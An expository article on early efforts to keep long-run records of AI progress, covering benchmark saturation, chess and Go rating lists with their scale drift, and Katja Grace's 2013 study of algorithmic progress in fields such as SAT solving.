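# Early efforts to track long-run AI progress across changing tasks

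## What makes a long record of AI progress hard to keep?

AI researchers compare systems by giving them the same test. For example, two programs label the same set of photographs, and the one that makes fewer mistakes counts as better. Such tests work well for ranking systems from the same year, but much less well for measuring progress over ten or thirty years, because few tests last that long. Before 2020, several people and groups still tried to keep long records, including Swedish computer-chess enthusiasts, a researcher in Berkeley, volunteers with web pages, a digital-rights organisation and a group at Stanford University.

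People have wanted records of AI progress for different reasons. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI), collected material for forecasts. If future minds are software, she reasoned, they may improve about as fast as algorithms do, so algorithms that reliably double in quality every six months to five years would suggest an "intelligence explosion" on a similar timescale. She also wanted to know whether progress came in jumps, since jumps would help one group get far ahead of the rest. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights organisation, launched its project in 2017 to separate hype from real progress and find out which kinds of AI needed legal and political attention first. It could find no good single source for the best results. Stanford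 HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017) started from a similar complaint, that even experts had trouble tracking the field. Working researchers mostly wanted to know which result they had to beat, and chess enthusiasts wanted to know which program was strongest. A current ranking is enough for both purposes, but a forecaster needs a score from 1990 to mean the same thing as a score from 2010, and hardly anyone designs a test to allow that comparison.

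### The terms

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. Researchers use ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, to measure how often a program correctly names the object in a photograph. The *metric* is the resulting number, such as the error rate, which is the share of photographs a program gets wrong. (EFF used "metric" for a test together with its score.) The *state of the art* is the best result reported on a benchmark by a given date. Geoffrey Hinton's team set the state of the art on ImageNet in October 2012 with an error rate of about 15%, when everyone else was near 25%.

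*Saturation* occurs when scores are so close to the maximum that a benchmark no longer separates systems. Eckersley and Nasser (2017) give an example in *Measuring the Progress of AI Research (Archived)*, the notebook that held EFF's data. Systems trained on 10,000 examples per task had solved bAbI, a set of 20 simple reading tasks from Facebook, but systems trained on 1,000 had not. A *retired task* is a test that no longer produces new comparable results, such as the Ing Cup, a competition for Go programs that ran until 2000. A *successor benchmark* is a harder or broader test that a research community adopts to replace an older one. For example, VQA 2.0 followed VQA 1.0, a set of questions about photographs.

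Anyone who still wants one long line after such a change has to *splice*, or join, two series of scores from different tests. Luke Muehlhauser did this in 2011 when he put chess ratings from a 1998 book by Hans Moravec on the same chart as ratings from a Swedish list. A splice is easier to justify when there is *overlap*, meaning that some systems were measured on both tests. The organisers of PASCAL VOC, a yearly contest in recognising objects in pictures, created overlap by also running entrants' programs on photographs from earlier years. An *anchor* is a fixed reference that stops a scale from drifting. Chess lists use the Elo rating, which is computed from game results so that the difference between two players' ratings predicts their expected score. If a list's maintainers always keep one old program at 2,000 points, every new program's rating is measured relative to that program.

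### Three sets of data

Machine-learning researchers usually split their examples into three sets. The system learns from the *training set*, and its developers compare versions and settings on the *validation set* (or "development set"). They leave the *test set* alone until the end. Only the test score should count, because a system can do well on training examples by memorising them, and developers can unintentionally pick the version that happens to suit the validation examples.

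Eckersley and Nasser list training, validation and test scores for Aristo, a program from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence that answered school science exams. On elementary-school questions with diagrams, it scored 41.8 on the training set, 41.3 on the validation set and 36.3 on the test set. On middle-school questions without diagrams, the scores rose slightly across the three sets, from 55.5 to 57.6 to 57.9. Someone charting progress on the elementary-school questions who took a training score from one paper and a test score from the next could record a fall of more than five points for a program that had not changed.

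The split also becomes less effective over time. If hundreds of teams check their work against the same public test set for years and publish whatever scores best, the test set gradually becomes another validation set.

### Four ways a series ends

A series of scores usually ends because the contest closes, scores reach the ceiling, the test data change every year, or the people keeping the record stop updating it.

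Contests produce good data while they last because the organisers set the same rules and deadline for everybody. The Go program that won the Ing Cup went on to play strong young human players, with a handicap in the program's favour that shrank as programs improved, so results from different years could be compared. Nobody staged those games after 2000. A Go program from 2005 therefore has no Ing result, and its other results came against different opponents under different conditions. Some contests remain useful for comparison after they close. The RSA challenge, which asked people to find the prime factors of large numbers, ran from 1991 to 2007, but the numbers stayed public and anyone can check a claimed answer by multiplying.

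Benchmarks have a ceiling, and small differences between scores near it are hard to interpret. If a system correctly answers a share *s* of a benchmark's *n* questions, the choice of questions gives its score a standard error of about √(*s*(1−*s*)/*n*). At 90% on 1,000 questions, this is roughly one percentage point, so a score of 91% is not reliable evidence that a system is better than one at 90%. Close to 100%, there is little left to gain, and mistakes in the answer key start to matter. On a chart, the line flattens as if progress had stopped, even if the systems are still improving at things the test does not cover.

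In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured saturation in 60 language-model benchmarks. Their index is exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the best and fifth-best models divided by the standard error of that gap. It is near 1 when the top five models are practically tied and near 0 when they are well spread out. On 29 of the 60 benchmarks, the index was at least 0.7, their threshold for high saturation. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those older than five, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. Keeping the test data private made no visible difference, but only four of the benchmarks were private, so the evidence is weak either way.

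The figure of 29 depends a good deal on how Akhtar and colleagues built their index. To stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, they calculated the standard error with the square root of *n*, the number of questions, instead of *n* itself. For a test of 10,000 questions, this makes the standard error ten times larger (3 points instead of 0.3, at a score of 90%), so more models look tied. With the ordinary *n*, the benchmarks ranked in much the same order, but fewer than one in five stayed in the same saturation band. The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so a hard test on which the five leading models do equally badly gets a high index too. Akhtar and colleagues call that case "stagnation" and concede that the available data rarely distinguish it from saturation. "Nearly half" is therefore a rough count of benchmarks that cannot rank the leading models, and some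 of those may become useful again when better models arrive. Still, if many tests stop ranking the leading models within two years, a record spanning decades will need several tests in succession.

Changing the questions every year avoids some of this but makes scores from different years hard to compare. The Loebner Prize was an annual chatbot contest based on a somewhat easier version of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a program from a person by conversation. From 2014 the organisers also put a standard list of questions to the entrants and rated each answer plausible, semi-plausible or implausible. Because the list had to be new each year, Eckersley and Nasser called the metric "not stable". If this year's winner scores ten points more than last year's, the program may be better or the questions may be easier. They suggested also putting each year's questions to the best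 entrants of earlier years, which would create overlap between years.

The SAT competition tests programs that work out whether a logical formula can be true. Its organisers reused some problems from earlier rounds and replaced others. Grace found that of 1,294 industrial and handcrafted problems in the 2007, 2009 and 2011 rounds, 279 appeared more than once and 14 appeared in all three, so she could compare solving times on the repeated problems. But the competition publishes its problems, so programmers can tune their solvers to the ones they expect to see again.

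Sometimes a record ends because the person keeping it stops, even though nothing is wrong with the test. EFF's notebook was active during 2017 and has had no update since. Papers with Code, a website that matched research papers with their software and benchmark results, shut down in July 2025. By then it had more than 1,500 leaderboards (tables of best results), according to the online-course company Coursera. In both cases researchers went on publishing scores, so a patient successor can fill the gap from the literature, with some guesswork about who tested what under which conditions. In May 2026, Niels (2026), an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face, announced such a successor to Papers with Code in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features*.

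A chess rating list is more fragile because its keepers make the data themselves by playing programs against each other, and nobody can later look up the results of games they didn't play. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) had played 164,540 games by the time of its last list, *SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31* (Sandin, 2023). Two younger lists, the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) and the Chess Engines Grand Tournament (CEGT), continue the same kind of work. Banks (2026) announced the latest CCRL ratings in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*. The founding years given below for all three lists come from the Chessprogramming wiki's *Engine Rating Lists*.

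| Effort | Keeper | Start | What it measured | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSDF list | Swedish Chess Computer Association | 1984 | Elo of chess programs | Last list 31 December 2023 |
| PASCAL VOC | Academic organisers | 2004, by Grace's account | Recognition of objects in photographs | Closed after 2012 |
| CCRL | Volunteer testers | 2005 | Elo of chess programs | Publishing in September 2026 |
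| CEGT | Volunteers; founder Heinz van Kempen | 2005 | Elo of chess programs | Publishing in 2025 |
| Go tournaments on the KGS server | KGS Go Server | 2005 (first data in Grace) | Ranks of Go programs | Grace's data end in 2013 |
| ImageNet contest | Academic organisers | 2010 | Error rate in naming objects | Ended 2017 |
| *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* | Katja Grace, MIRI | 2013 | Speed, strength and accuracy in six fields | Single report |
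| Volunteer tables | Rodrigo Benenson (vision), Gabriel Synnaeve (speech) | By 2017 | Best published results | EFF merged their data into its notebook in 2017 |
| AI Progress Measurement | EFF | 2017 | Best results on problems across AI | No updates since 2017 |
| AI Index | Stanford University | 2017 | Activity in the field and technical performance | Yearly editions, at least to 2025 |
| Papers with Code | Robert Stojnic and others | 2018 | Best results, with papers and software | Closed July 2025, relaunched May 2026 |

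### Fast or slow depends on the scale

Even with an unbroken series, the apparent rate of progress depends on the scale used to measure it. Progress that slows down on one scale speeds up on another, as Grace pointed out with the example of a chess program whose speed doubles. Such a program searches a tree of possible moves. With more speed, she wrote, the number of positions it examines grows exponentially, the number of levels it searches grows logarithmically, and its Elo rating grows linearly.

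The three are hard to compare in those terms, but she also gives concrete figures. David Levy and Monty Newborn estimated that a program needs six times the speed to search one level deeper. In the 1970s Ken Thompson played versions of his program Belle against each other and found that each extra level was worth about 200 Elo points for programs rated between 1,400 and 2,000. If the speed doubles six times, the program examines 64 times as many positions, but it searches only about 2.3 levels deeper (the logarithm of 64 to base 6) and gains roughly 460 points. Each doubling adds the same amount, about 0.39 of a level and 77 points.

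The same series of machines can show accelerating, steady or slowing progress, depending on what is measured and what it is plotted against. If hardware speed doubles at regular intervals, the number of positions examined curves steeply upward over the years, while search depth and Elo rise in straight lines. Plotted against speed instead of years, positions rise in a straight line and the other two flatten out. Grace's three descriptions are consistent only if "logarithmically" refers to depth against speed and "linearly" to Elo against the number of doublings. Thompson also found that above 2,000 points each further level of search added less, so Elo rises more slowly there even if speed keeps doubling at the same rate.

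Percentage scores have the same problem. Grace noted that progress in machine translation seemed to have slowed when measured by percentage accuracy, but argued that a one-point gain above 90% adds more to a translator's usefulness than a one-point gain between 30% and 40%. Going from 90% to 91% removes a tenth of the remaining errors, while going from 30% to 31% removes about one in seventy. If users care about errors, a curve that flattens near the top may therefore hide quite rapid improvement.

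No scale is correct for every purpose. Elo ratings are enough for someone choosing a chess program. Grace wanted to know whether AI that improves itself would speed up exponentially, and she thought the interesting measure for that question was probably the one in which people also count the inputs. This rule is sensible but hard to apply because, by her account, inputs such as researchers' time are generally harder to measure than results.

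## How have chess and Go programs been rated across decades?

Games have produced the longest records of machine performance because their rules stay the same. A chess program from 1985 can still play one from 2025, but if the newer program wins every time, even a few hundred games would reveal little about how much stronger it is. Record-keepers therefore need a scale that compares two programs through their results against other programs.

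### From results to ratings

Most of them use the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for human players. In its usual modern form it rests on one assumption. Two programs have strengths *a* and *b*, and the first program's expected score against the second is *E* = *a*/(*a* + *b*). A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point, so the expected score is the chance of winning plus half the chance of a draw. Ratings put strength on a logarithmic scale: the first program's lead in rating points is *D* = 400 × log₁₀(*a*/*b*). Substituting this into the first expression gives

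*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

For a lead of 200 rating points, 10^(−200/400) is about 0.316, so the stronger program's expected score is 1/1.316, or 76%. It should score about 3.16 points for each point its opponent scores. If program A leads B by 200 rating points and B leads C by 200, the model multiplies the two ratios, so A should score 3.16 × 3.16 = 10 points for each of C's, which is 10/11 or 91%, even if A and C never play each other. A longer chain can connect a program from the 1980s with a current one, provided that each generation plays the next and that strengths do multiply in this way.

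Testers use the formula in reverse. If a program scores a share *s* against an opponent, they rate it 400 × log₁₀(*s*/(1−*s*)) points higher, so a score of 60% means a lead of about 70 points. With thousands of games among hundreds of programs, a computer searches for the ratings that best fit all the results. The calculation uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 300 points to every program would not change any prediction. Testers therefore have to choose the level of the scale themselves, and they cannot tell from games between programs whether that level has moved.

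Accurate ratings also require many games. Between equal programs, one percentage point of score is worth about 7 rating points. After 100 games without draws, the 95% interval is nearly plus or minus 70 points, and draws narrow it somewhat. In 1989 SSDF, the Swedish association, rated Mephisto Polgar, a dedicated chess computer, at 2,057 after 94 games. After 1,693 games its rating was 1,973. Random errors like this partly cancel along a chain. Ten links with a standard error of 10 points each produce a total standard error of about 32 points, while a bias of 10 points in the same direction at every link adds up to 100 points.

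### Three ways to run a chess list

SSDF members played the games at home on their own computers, usually in matches of 20, and the association refused results from anyone with a commercial interest in computer chess. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF*, the association grew out of a group that Johan Enroth founded in 1979 around a magazine called *PLY*. Göran Grottling ran the list at first, Thoralf Karlsson took it over in 1990, and Lars Sandin became chairman in 2013. According to Sandin and Haworth's *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2019-12* (2019), each side had two hours for its first 40 moves and one hour for the next 20, so a 60-move game could take six hours. This is one reason four decades of work produced fewer than 165,000 games.

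Each entry on the Swedish list is a program running on a particular machine. When members bought faster computers, they entered programs again on the new hardware and kept the old entries. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05 (2023)* rates Arasan 23.4 at 3,439 on an Intel Q6600 processor and at 3,524 on the newer AMD 1800X. The better computer added 85 points, although that figure is rough because the program played only 160 games on the newer machine. SSDF dropped old machines from the printed list but kept their games in the calculation, which helped keep ratings comparable over time.

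CCRL instead tries to give every program the same amount of computation. Under its early rules, each volunteer ran a speed test with a program called Crafty and set the clock accordingly. A machine that finished the test in 48 seconds, like the reference Athlon processor, got 40 minutes for 40 moves, and a machine that took 55 seconds got 46 minutes. The testers later switched the reference to an Intel i7-4770K, the speed test to the program Stockfish 10, and the time limit to 15 minutes. Programs still get the same computation as before if the Intel chip is about 2.7 times as fast as the Athlon. However, programs that can use several processor cores at once keep that advantage, and it counts towards their rating.

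CCRL's testers also switch off "pondering" (calculating during the opponent's turn) and learning between games, and they replace each program's own library of opening moves with a general one. They therefore rate the part of a program that chooses moves, whereas SSDF rated something close to the product a customer bought. SSDF let programs use their own opening libraries, which some programmers tuned to beat particular rivals. SSDF disliked this but thought it could do little except test each program against many opponents, including old ones.

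CEGT keeps several lists with different time limits. Its main list passed two million games in August 2025, according to CEGT tester Schüle (2025), in *CEGT*, and three of its other lists had stopped by then. The main list is still called "40/20", but Schüle (2026), in *CEGT*, gave its time limit as ten minutes plus five seconds a move, so the name no longer describes the test conditions. The main list gained 14,242 games in the three weeks between that February update and a later one, Schüle (2026), in *CEGT*, while SSDF added about 1,500 in its last seven months.

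### Fixing the level against people

SSDF wanted its ratings to be comparable to those of Swedish club players, so its members arranged several hundred games between computers and people in serious tournaments and used the results to set the level of the list. The early levels were too high. The Chessprogramming wiki lists cuts of 49 and then 23 points in 1985, 17 to 22 in 1986, 3 in 1987, 18 in 1988 and about 70 in 1989. SSDF cut another 100 points in 2000 because the top programs' ratings were too high for their results against people.

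Subtracting 100 points from every rating was an odd way to correct a problem with the top programs. If the weaker programs had about the right ratings in 1999, the cut left them 100 points too low a year later. The gaps between programs may have been too large, so that a 200-point lead over another program was worth less than 200 points against people, and a uniform cut leaves those gaps unchanged. Comparing programs with people was also getting harder. By the mid-1990s SSDF already had trouble arranging meaningful games against human players as programs improved, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

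Pohl (2026), who runs a rating list in *Stefan Pohl Computer Chess*, no longer compares programs with people. He calls his unit "Celo", for computer Elo, and holds the rating of the current release of Stockfish, a free program, at 3,905.

### Fifty points a year and the jump of 2008

Grace took the ratings of SSDF's year-end leaders from a table on Wikipedia and found fairly smooth growth of about 50 points a year from 1985 to 2007. An older estimate, made by L. Stephen Coles in 1994, was about 40 points a year since 1960. At 50 points a year, ratings rise 1,100 points in 22 years, and a program 1,100 points behind should score about one point in 560 games. Testing that prediction directly would take an impractical number of games, so it depends on the chain of results linking the two programs through others of intermediate strength.

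The figure also depends on how the table handles the recalibrations. From 1986 to 2000, SSDF lowered its scale by about 210 points in all. If the table uses each rating as originally published, programs gained nearly 60 points a year relative to one another, and the cuts hid part of that gain. The lower figure might still be better for comparing programs with people, since SSDF made the cuts to match human results. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses the same Wikipedia table, and its compilers had not verified the numbers.

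AI Impacts, a research group that looks for sudden jumps in the history of technology, measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. It found no jump of ten years or more on the Swedish list between 1984 and 2018. The only one that stood out was a four-year jump in 2008, or roughly 200 points at the previous rate.

When SSDF updated the Swedish list, it moved from a 1.2 GHz processor to a 2.4 GHz one with four cores and a 64-bit operating system, and the average program gained 120 points. In the same update, Deep Rybka 3 replaced Rybka 2.3.1 as the leader. It is impossible to tell from the list alone how much of the new record came from the program.

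Grace separated the effects of the new program and the new hardware by looking at CCRL and CEGT, which had also begun to test Rybka but had not changed their hardware. Their top ratings also jumped, but by roughly 120 points less than SSDF's. So the new program was a real advance, and the new hardware added about as much as SSDF's average suggested. This result is fairly solid, though it doesn't show how much of chess progress as a whole came from hardware. The comparison was possible only because three groups had measured the same programs under different rules.

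After 2008 the top rating on the Swedish list fell about as often as it rose. Grace thought this made little sense, since the older programs were still on the list. Selection explains at least part of it, because the leader is often a program that has been both strong and lucky, and luck affects its rating less as it plays more games. Mephisto Polgar lost 84 points in this way. In 1994 SSDF looked at the 28 programs it had added since the autumn of 1991 and found that half had risen and half had fallen, and that most of those that fell had started with high ratings. SSDF attributed this to pure chance, but it is what one would expect if early leaders owe some of their rating to luck. A chart of the best rating at each date will therefore be slightly too high whenever a new leader has played few games.

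### The drop of 2012

At the start of 2012, all the top programs on one of CEGT's fast lists lost about 200 points. The programs had not become weaker, since the December 2011 versions could still be run. Grace concluded that the testers had probably adjusted their method. The drop does not seem to have been correcting an error from 2008, even though the two changes were of similar size, because all three lists jumped in 2008 and only CEGT's fell in 2012. Graham Banks of CCRL told Grace that some late jumps on CCRL's list also most likely came from experiments with the rating method.

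A shift that changes every rating equally doesn't affect comparisons within a single edition. It introduces an error when someone builds a chart from archived editions, as Grace had to, and joins a rating from 2011 to one from 2012. Subtracting the shift corrects the error, provided that enough programs appear in both editions. It is safer to take the ratings of old and new programs from one recent calculation.

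CCRL (2026) rates old and new chess programs together on a blitz (fast chess) list dated 16 May, based on 1,961,809 games by 2,782 programs. Stockfish 17.1, released in 2025, leads the list with 3,792 points. Rybka 4.1, released in 2011, has 3,212. The 580-point gap gives Stockfish an expected score of 97% against Rybka and amounts to a gain of about 40 points a year. Part of that gain comes from hardware, since Stockfish ran on eight cores and Rybka on four. Still, programs had plenty of room to improve when Grace wrote in 2013 that the available ratings showed no progress since 2008. Those ratings reflected a pause and problems with some of the lists.

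### Chess after neural networks

For decades, programmers wrote the rules that chess programs used to judge positions, such as how much a knight or a safe king was worth. Most leading programs now use a neural network that learned from examples how to judge positions. In May 2023, Lc0, whose network learned by playing against itself, became the first program rated above 3,600 on the Swedish list, with 3,610 after 297 games. Rebel, an old program, returned with a neural network and entered the list in tenth place.

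These programs have made equal hardware harder to define. Lc0 runs its large network on a graphics card, while Stockfish runs on ordinary processor cores. CCRL's speed test can match one processor to another, but not processor cores to a graphics card. In the forum thread *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* (2026), testers discussed whether it was fair for a championship to give Stockfish 512 processor threads and Lc0 eight graphics cards. One could match the hardware by price, electricity use or number of operations, and each choice would give a different rating gap.

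Draws are a more serious problem for the scale. In CCRL's blitz list, 45.9% of all games ended in draws, but for the leading programs the share was between about 75% and 90%. A program that draws 85% of its games against a rival and wins the rest scores 57.5%, which the Elo formula converts to a lead of only 53 points. Elo ratings have no maximum, but if good enough play always draws, the best programs will still end up with similar ratings.

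Pohl's answer is to start from openings that heavily favour White. The programs play each opening twice, swapping colours, so that neither benefits from it overall. Even so, 63.4% of the 27,000 games on his November 2026 list were draws. White won 36.4% and Black won only 40 games. In effect, a program has to win with White and avoid losing with Black. Stockfish 16, from June 2023, is rated 3,811 on this list and Stockfish 19, from September 2026, is rated 3,905, a gain of about 30 points a year. This rate can't be read as a continuation of the older trend of 50 points a year, because the size of the rating gaps depends on how lopsided the openings are. Chess with unbalanced openings is a successor benchmark, even though the rules and the rating unit look the same.

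The top rating in 2026 depends heavily on whose list one opens. Stockfish 18 appears on at least four with these ratings:

| List | Date | Conditions | Stockfish 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCRL, Fischer Random (Banks) | September 2026 | Shuffled starting position | 4,093 |
| Pohl | November 2026 | Unbalanced openings, one thread | 3,875 |
| CCRL, Chess324 (Banks) | September 2026 | Another form of shuffled start | 3,829 |
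| CEGT, main list (Schüle) | February 2026 | One processor | 3,612 |

One program's ratings differ by as much as 481 points between lists. Most of that difference reflects where each group set its scale and which opponents it used, so a chart that moved from one list to another could show several years of progress or decline that never happened. Rankings vary less between lists, though closely rated programs can change places. Reckless 0.9.0 leads Stockfish 18 by 8 points in Fischer Random, trails it by 7 in Chess324 and has the same rating on CEGT's main list.

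### Go: counting in stones

Go players measured skill in handicap stones long before anyone rated programs. Players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory, and the weaker player may start with extra stones on the board. Amateur ranks run from about 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan upwards, and a difference of one rank is worth roughly one handicap stone. A program that needs 13 stones against a given opponent is better than one that needs 17.

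The Ing Cup's games against young players measured programs' strength in handicap stones. Grace puts these opponents, teenagers in professional training, at about 6 dan on the European scale. The prizes grew as the handicap shrank. Each result bounded a program's strength, so a program that won with 15 stones and lost with 13 had a strength somewhere between the two. The record improved by a little less than a stone a year on average, but it went from 17 stones to 13 in one year and at another point did not change for three years. Some of this unevenness came from the format, because the handicap changed in steps of two stones.

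Ordinary tournaments were much less informative. University of Alberta's *Computer Go Tournament Results* lists Goliath as the winner in Hamburg in 1988, with eight wins and one loss, and Many Faces as the winner in San Francisco in 1999, with three wins and no losses. Those scores don't show how many handicap stones Many Faces could have given Goliath. The Computer Go Ladder, a list that UCSF hosted, was more informative because it placed new programs through handicap games on the Internet Go Server.

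From 2005, the best evidence of Go programs' strength came from the KGS Go Server, where programs earned ranks in games against people. According to KGS's *Anchors*, the server shifts all the computed ranks together so that they run from about 30 kyu to 9 dan. Zen19, a strong program that joined in 2009, rose by nearly one dan per year. Part of that rise came from more powerful hardware, because programs' owners could use any machines they liked and tended to bring bigger ones to important competitions.

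Grace estimated that Go programs improved by about one stone a year over three decades. The evidence is much stronger for the later years than for the earlier ones. David Fotland, who wrote Many Faces, warned that estimates from before KGS were poor because programs rarely entered human tournaments and so had no ratings. The Ing games support the figure for the 1990s, but for the 1980s there is little evidence except what people in the field remembered.

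### Monte Carlo search and AlphaGo

Around 2006 Go programmers adopted Monte Carlo methods, in which a program plays many quick, partly random games from the current position to the end and favours the moves that lead to the most wins. Weddslist's *Eighteenth KGS Computer Go Tournament* explains that these programs play better when they maximise the chance of winning instead of the margin, so they give points away once a win is certain. A record based on margins would therefore have missed much of the improvement that showed in wins, ranks and handicaps.

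The main record of games between Go programs is the Computer Go Server (CGOS), where anyone can connect a program to play. Each side gets 15 minutes for a whole game on the full board, according to Satorian's *CGOS Bot Operators Community*. *CGOS max rating graph* (Yamashita, 2020) plots the best rating over time. The best rating rose slowly from the arrival of Monte Carlo search in 2006 until 2012, then jumped sharply on the full board in 2016, when programs began to use deep learning. On the small 9 by 9 board, further improvement looked very hard.

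The jump came from AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind that combined Monte Carlo search with neural networks. Playing without a handicap, it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016. Grace's data end in 2013, when programs played at the level of strong amateurs. At a stone a year, they would have gained only two or three stones by the match with Lee, so the old trend did not predict his defeat. It is harder to say how many stones above the trend AlphaGo was, because winning an even match shows that a program needs no handicap but not how many stones it could give its opponent.

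The server's graph does not establish the size of the break either, because CGOS was down from 2012 to 2015 and part of the jump may be ordinary progress from those years. Yamashita also noted that the time limit on the full board fell from 20 minutes to 15 after the gap, which if anything made the later programs play a little worse.

After AlphaGo, the older Go scales no longer worked for the best programs. Ranks on KGS end at about 9 dan, and a handicap in the program's favour makes no sense when the program is stronger than any person. That left only Elo ratings from games between programs.

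### A fixed anchor and a drifting scale

The anchor on CGOS is GNU Go, an old free program whose rating the operators fix at 1,800. By about 2020, the best programs were rated above 4,000. GNU Go should score about one point in 300,000 games against an opponent rated 2,200 points higher, so direct games between them are almost useless for measuring the gap. Only games involving programs of intermediate strength connect the top of the scale to the anchor.

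Yamashita described how ratings near the top become compressed. If the strongest program is rated 3,600 and one worth 4,000 joins, the older program drops to about 3,550 and the new one settles at about 3,950. The same thing happens again when the next one joins. The live standings had a second program as an anchor, a version of Leela Zero, which is a free copy of DeepMind's method. Yamashita raised its rating on the server by 568 points, from 3,102 to 3,670, to match the list he calculated from the whole history of games.

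Rémi Coulom, who wrote the program Crazy Stone, reported in *CGOS rating has drifted a lot* (2021) that a new version was rated lower than his version from three years before, even though the new one won almost all the games between them. He suspected that strong programs were losing to weak ones by running out of time. Yamashita removed those games, and then games between versions of the same program, which cut the data from 731,369 games to 592,249. The old Crazy Stone was still rated higher, so neither kind of game fully explained the discrepancy.

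Coulom then connected a program with the same network and hardware as the old version. He reported in Yamashita's discussion *CGOS source on github* (2021) that the old entry was rated 4,065 and its near-copy 3,618. The scale had apparently drifted by about 450 points in three years, and Coulom called the server's all-time ranking "a bit meaningless".

His new explanation was that most of the old Monte Carlo programs had left. They beat GNU Go easily and lost easily to the neural-network programs, so their games had connected the ratings of the two. Without them, a new program had to earn its rating against different opponents, and the rating came out lower. Yamashita had seen something similar in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Ichiyo Shimizu, then the strongest woman professional, had scored 18% against men and 65% against other women. Her rating was 1,578 from all her games but 1,286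 when he left out those against women. Men and women seldom played each other, so few games connected their ratings. The hypothesis fits the Go data, though nobody in the discussion tested it by bringing the missing programs back.

To try to fix this, Yamashita had the rating software treat the old Crazy Stone and its near-copy as one program, which is how one would use an overlap to join two periods. The combined entry was rated 3,778. But the rating of Zen, another old program, moved only from 3,999 to 3,968, and Coulom concluded that the repair had fixed nothing. Linking one shared program corrected its own rating but hardly any others, so joining two periods well requires many shared programs, preferably of different kinds.

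Even with many shared programs, one number per program may not be enough. Go has a pattern called a ladder, a chase that zigzags across the board and whose outcome can depend on a single stone at the far side. Many networks trained only by self-play misread ladders, especially with little search time. Coulom found that a tiny version of Crazy Stone, with 15 trial continuations per move, had twice beaten a strong Leela Zero through nearly the same ladder. David Wu, who wrote the strong program KataGo, pointed out that such weaknesses break the rule that leads add up along a chain. For example, A may beat B and B may beat C, but C can beat A by exploiting its weakness.

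The ratings then depend on which programs take part. Brian Lee, another participant, imagined a server for rock, paper, scissors with one program that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and two that always play scissors. If each program plays every other once, rock scores two points out of three, each scissors one and a half, and paper one. Rock comes first only because someone entered scissors twice. The worry was plausible because CGOS in 2021 had a great many versions of Leela Zero and KataGo.

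Wu suggested borrowing a practice from computer chess by starting games from positions that professionals had reached after about 20 moves, with each pair of programs playing both sides. That would reduce the effect of a few opening traps, one of which he thought might occur in as many as 30% of the games between some pairs, but it would not fix the problem with ladders. He expected a bigger improvement from keeping a variety of programs connected for years, which is impossible for programs whose owners have already switched them off.

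## What did the 2013 study of six fields of algorithms find?

MIRI's *"Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains" Released* defines algorithmic progress as "better performance per fixed amount of computing hardware". Most algorithms can't be rated by playing against opponents, so researchers give old and new programs the same problems and compare their solving times or error rates. Grace examined records of this kind for satisfiability solving, factoring, mixed integer programming, physics simulation and machine learning, alongside the chess and Go ratings.

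Her main finding was that gains from algorithms had been 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware, and that most progress came in small steps. The evidence is very uneven. Outside games, only the satisfiability contests and one series on mixed integer programming came close to holding hardware fixed. For the other fields, she had to estimate hardware's contribution or leave it undetermined. She called the study "a collection of first glances" and based it on contest results, lecture slides, a report that argued for research funding, and emails from researchers.

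Grace also expected her sample to overstate progress. People tend to write about algorithms that are improving quickly, so anyone looking for data will find the fast-moving fields first. Easily measured qualities may also improve faster than others, especially when developers use the measurements to guide their work. For example, a program's accuracy at transcribing speech in one setting is easier to measure than the range of settings it can handle, but users may care more about the range.

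She therefore trusted contests more than retrospective accounts. Contest organisers choose problems before they know the results, whereas someone giving a talk about past progress can pick the problems that improved most. Still, she thought an optimistic sample could show how fast algorithms improve at best.

### Satisfiability solving

A satisfiability (SAT) solver looks for a choice of true and false for each variable that makes a whole formula true. Here is a small formula:

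(*x* or *y*) and (not *x* or *y*) and (not *y* or *z*)

Each bracket is a *clause*, and all the clauses have to be true. If *x* is false, (*x* or *y*) requires *y* to be true, and if *x* is true, (not *x* or *y*) does too. So *y* must be true, and then (not *y* or *z*) requires *z* to be true. With *y* and *z* both true, the formula is satisfied. If the clause (not *y* or not *z*) is added, *z* has to be both true and false, so the solver should report that the formula is unsatisfiable.

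A formula with *n* variables has 2ⁿ possible combinations of values, which is eight for three variables and about 10³⁰ for 100. Solvers avoid checking every combination, and Malik's slides on the history of the field describe how widely solvers are used in chip design. A formula's size is a poor guide to its difficulty. Järvisalo, Le Berre and colleagues report in *The International SAT Solver Competitions* that in 2011 at least one solver solved a formula of 10 million variables from a practical application, while none could solve a handcrafted formula of 141 variables within the time limit.

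In the SAT competition, every solver runs on the same machines. The organisers use industrial problems, handcrafted problems (often designed to be difficult) and random problems. Grace analysed the contests of 2007, 2009 and 2011, which produced 190,074 results on 3,015 problems. She found 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in two consecutive contests and that at least one solver could solve. For each problem, she compared the fastest time in one contest with the fastest time in the next.

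### Averaging the speed-ups

To combine 189 speed-ups into one number, she had to decide how much weight to give each problem. The solving times ranged over about six orders of magnitude, so adding them up would have made the result depend almost entirely on the slowest problems. For example, if one problem goes from 1,000 seconds to 900 and another goes from 1 second to 0.1, the total falls by only about 10%, even though the second problem now takes a tenth of the time.

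Grace instead divided each problem's later time by its earlier time and averaged the ratios. In this example the ratios are 0.9 and 0.1, so the average is 0.5. Total time would change by this factor if solvers initially spent equal time on each problem.

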